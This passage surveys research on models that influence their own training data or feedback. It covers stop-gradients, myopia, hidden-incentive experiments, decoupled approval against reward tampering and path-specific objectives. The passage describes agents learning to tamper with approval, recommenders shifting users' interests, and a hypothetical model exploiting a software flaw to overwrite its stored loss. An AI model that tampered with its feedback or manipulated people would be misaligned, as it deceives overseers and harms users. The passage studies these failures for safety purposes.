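Oesterheld and colleagues give Q-learning as another example. A model that learns the average score of each possible forecast and then publishes the one with the best average also reaches the performative optimum. So do methods that estimate the forecast's effect on the data and include that effect in the gradient.

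A search over training settings can bring the effect back even if every training step has a stop-gradient. Suppose a developer tries many learning rates and keeps the one with the lowest loss over a whole run. If each model's forecasts influence its later outcomes, the search favours settings whose models make events more predictable. A developer who wants accurate forecasts therefore has to check both how the whole process selects models and how it computes gradients.

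### Partial agency

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) describes partial agents, systems that optimize through some channels of influence and ignore others. One example is a forecaster that changes its beliefs to match the world but doesn't change the world to match its beliefs. Another is a myopic agent, which maximizes reward in the current round and ignores later rounds.

Demski asks why such systems are so common when a full optimizer could score higher. The proposed answer is that learning usually happens in separate episodes, so it gives little credit for effects that carry over from one episode to another.

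Suppose a model could answer one question slightly worse in a way that makes the next question much easier. Training on the first answer weakens the parts of the network that made it worse. Training on the second strengthens whatever produced the good answer, including parts that only exploited the easier question. Because training on the first answer doesn't weaken these parts, they should eventually replace the ones that did the manipulating. Demski notes that manipulation could persist if the same weights happened to both manipulate the next question and exploit it, though this arrangement would be fragile.

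A commenter attributed the effect to the usual assumption that training examples are independent. Demski replied that the effect also appears in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable hypothesis and makes no such assumption. Under this method, a hypothesis that predicts the easier data well gains weight whether or not it helped make the data easier.

Another commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms might favour models that sacrifice current accuracy for later gains. Demski doubted that the effect would last, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. In experiments published the following year, selection between models did favour this trade-off, at least in small simulations.

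### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied models that change the distribution of their own future data. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve the score but the training method doesn't teach it. They built two small tests to find out when training reveals such incentives.

In the supervised test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other has no randomness at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces the error at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this.

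The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 per round, compared with −½ for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to consider only the current reward, so it should defect. It almost always did when they used a basic policy-gradient method.

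They then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. Models trained in large populations often failed both tests, although the loss and reward were the same as before. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

Selection over a longer period explains part of this result, because a model that cooperated earlier in the interval has a higher reward at the end. But some models failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a model that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so selection favours it for a reward that its previous action produced.

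Setting a Q-learning agent to ignore future rewards isn't enough to make it behave myopically, even without any population. In three of five runs, such an agent still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, with a reward of −½. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting.

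Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a model cooperates, the next model in that copy benefits, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In both tests, this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. However, with ten models and selection after every step, models still cooperated in up to 20% of actions.

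Context swapping didn't work well in a more complex simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article increases their interest in its topic and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change among models with more than 60% accuracy and less among models with lower accuracy.

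The simulation includes these user effects by design, so it doesn't show how large they are on a real news site. The results also don't directly test a search over learning rates alone, because population-based training copies the models' weights too. Copying weights lets selection favour manipulation much more directly.

### Blocking the influence of an action

Reinforcement learning agents have to influence the world, so a designer can't hold all outcomes constant. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that blocks only an agent's influence on the feedback that trains it. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor how good the other would be, and learns only from that answer.

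Suppose useful work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 points to whatever feedback arrives next. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and work gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 points to the feedback on both actions. Feedback on work then averages 6 and feedback on tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

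Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy-gradient update is the same as with honest feedback if tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering added 10 points only to answers about tampering, the averages would be 1 for work and 5 for tampering, and the method would no longer protect against tampering. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the method to a stop-gradient on the approval signal, which remains usable when the signal has no derivative.

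In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained with standard methods learned to tamper, while those trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed their task well. The approval in these tests was synthetic and accounted for long-term consequences. A human supervisor would have to judge those consequences correctly, because the agent optimizes only the approval of its current action.

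In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize the idea to any part of the world that a designer doesn't want an agent to use as a means to an end. They call such a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. Their method calculates the reward an action would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have after a default action. A news recommender could then earn reward for finding articles that fit a reader's existing interests, but not for changing those interests.

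The best forecast under the path-specific objective depends on the default. In the concert example, a default forecast of 0.5 leads to a sell-out probability of 0.4, so the best forecast is 0.4. But publishing that forecast changes the probability to 0.36. The objective removes the reward for influencing fans without making the forecast accurate. Using each new forecast as the next default turns the method into retraining, which converges to 1/3.

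Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't measure these path-specific effects beyond one time step, so a designer needs a causal model of the environment. An agent with no incentive to change people's beliefs may still change them by accident. The method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to be harmful, and nobody has a general way to prove that.

### Accurate forecasts can still do harm

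Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, which changes the probability of a run. The forecast matches the resulting probability at 10%, 60% and 90%, which are the fixed points. With small steps and a stop-gradient, training ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The 90% forecast is accurate, but publishing it can ruin the bank.

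Removing the stop-gradient doesn't solve this problem. A search for the forecast with the lowest expected squared error would choose 100%, and the bank would then suffer a run about 95% of the time. Treutlein and Hudson reply that training with a stop-gradient at least doesn't select between fixed points by score. The outcome depends on the starting point and the procedure, so a designer could restrict the model to questions with a single, safe fixed point. They consider it safest to ask only about events that the forecast can't influence.

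A fixed point can also have the worst score of any forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the highest loss. The same happens with concert forecasts if f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is ½, with an expected loss of 0.25, whereas forecasts of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of 0.10. The fixed point's high loss is a defect if the designer wants predictable events, but not if the forecast is meant to tell readers the true probability.

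Some forecasts are useful because they prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks too pessimistic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar point about medical predictions meant to prevent the illness. A designer who rewarded forecasts only for matching the outcome after people reacted would miss the benefit of these warnings.

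*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An observer who only compares forecasts with outcomes therefore can't tell whether the model described events or helped cause them. The observer would need to find out what happens after different forecasts, for example by randomly varying or withholding some of them.

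### What a trained model aims for

Blocking a gradient limits what training rewards, but it doesn't determine what goal a capable model will pursue afterwards. Wei Dai raised this objection in the comments on *Partial Agency*. Training might produce a model that plans toward a goal of its own, such as keeping the loss value stored in the computer's memory low. It would give good answers as long as that was the easiest way to keep the value low. If it became capable enough, it might instead produce an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the value.

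Another commenter thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer and training would probably find a simpler goal first. Wei Dai answered that simpler goals wouldn't score as well on sufficiently varied data, so continued training might replace them. Demski accepted that myopia stops a model from sacrificing one answer to improve another but doesn't guarantee that the model will never change the world to fit its answers.

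Another comment described how the problem could arise after training. Suppose a model aims to give accurate answers and keeps learning about the world while in use. It eventually learns that a memory location stores the correct answers and that the contents always agree with the model's original goal. Depending on how the model represents goals, it might start to treat those contents as the goal. A stop-gradient on the training loss couldn't prevent this, because the change happens while the model updates its picture of the world.

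This discussion is about possible future models and offers no experimental evidence. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own results, because a model can learn a different objective even if training rewards only accurate forecasts. Their theorems describe what happens if a training procedure converges on the forecasts it scores, but don't cover how the resulting model behaves on new questions.
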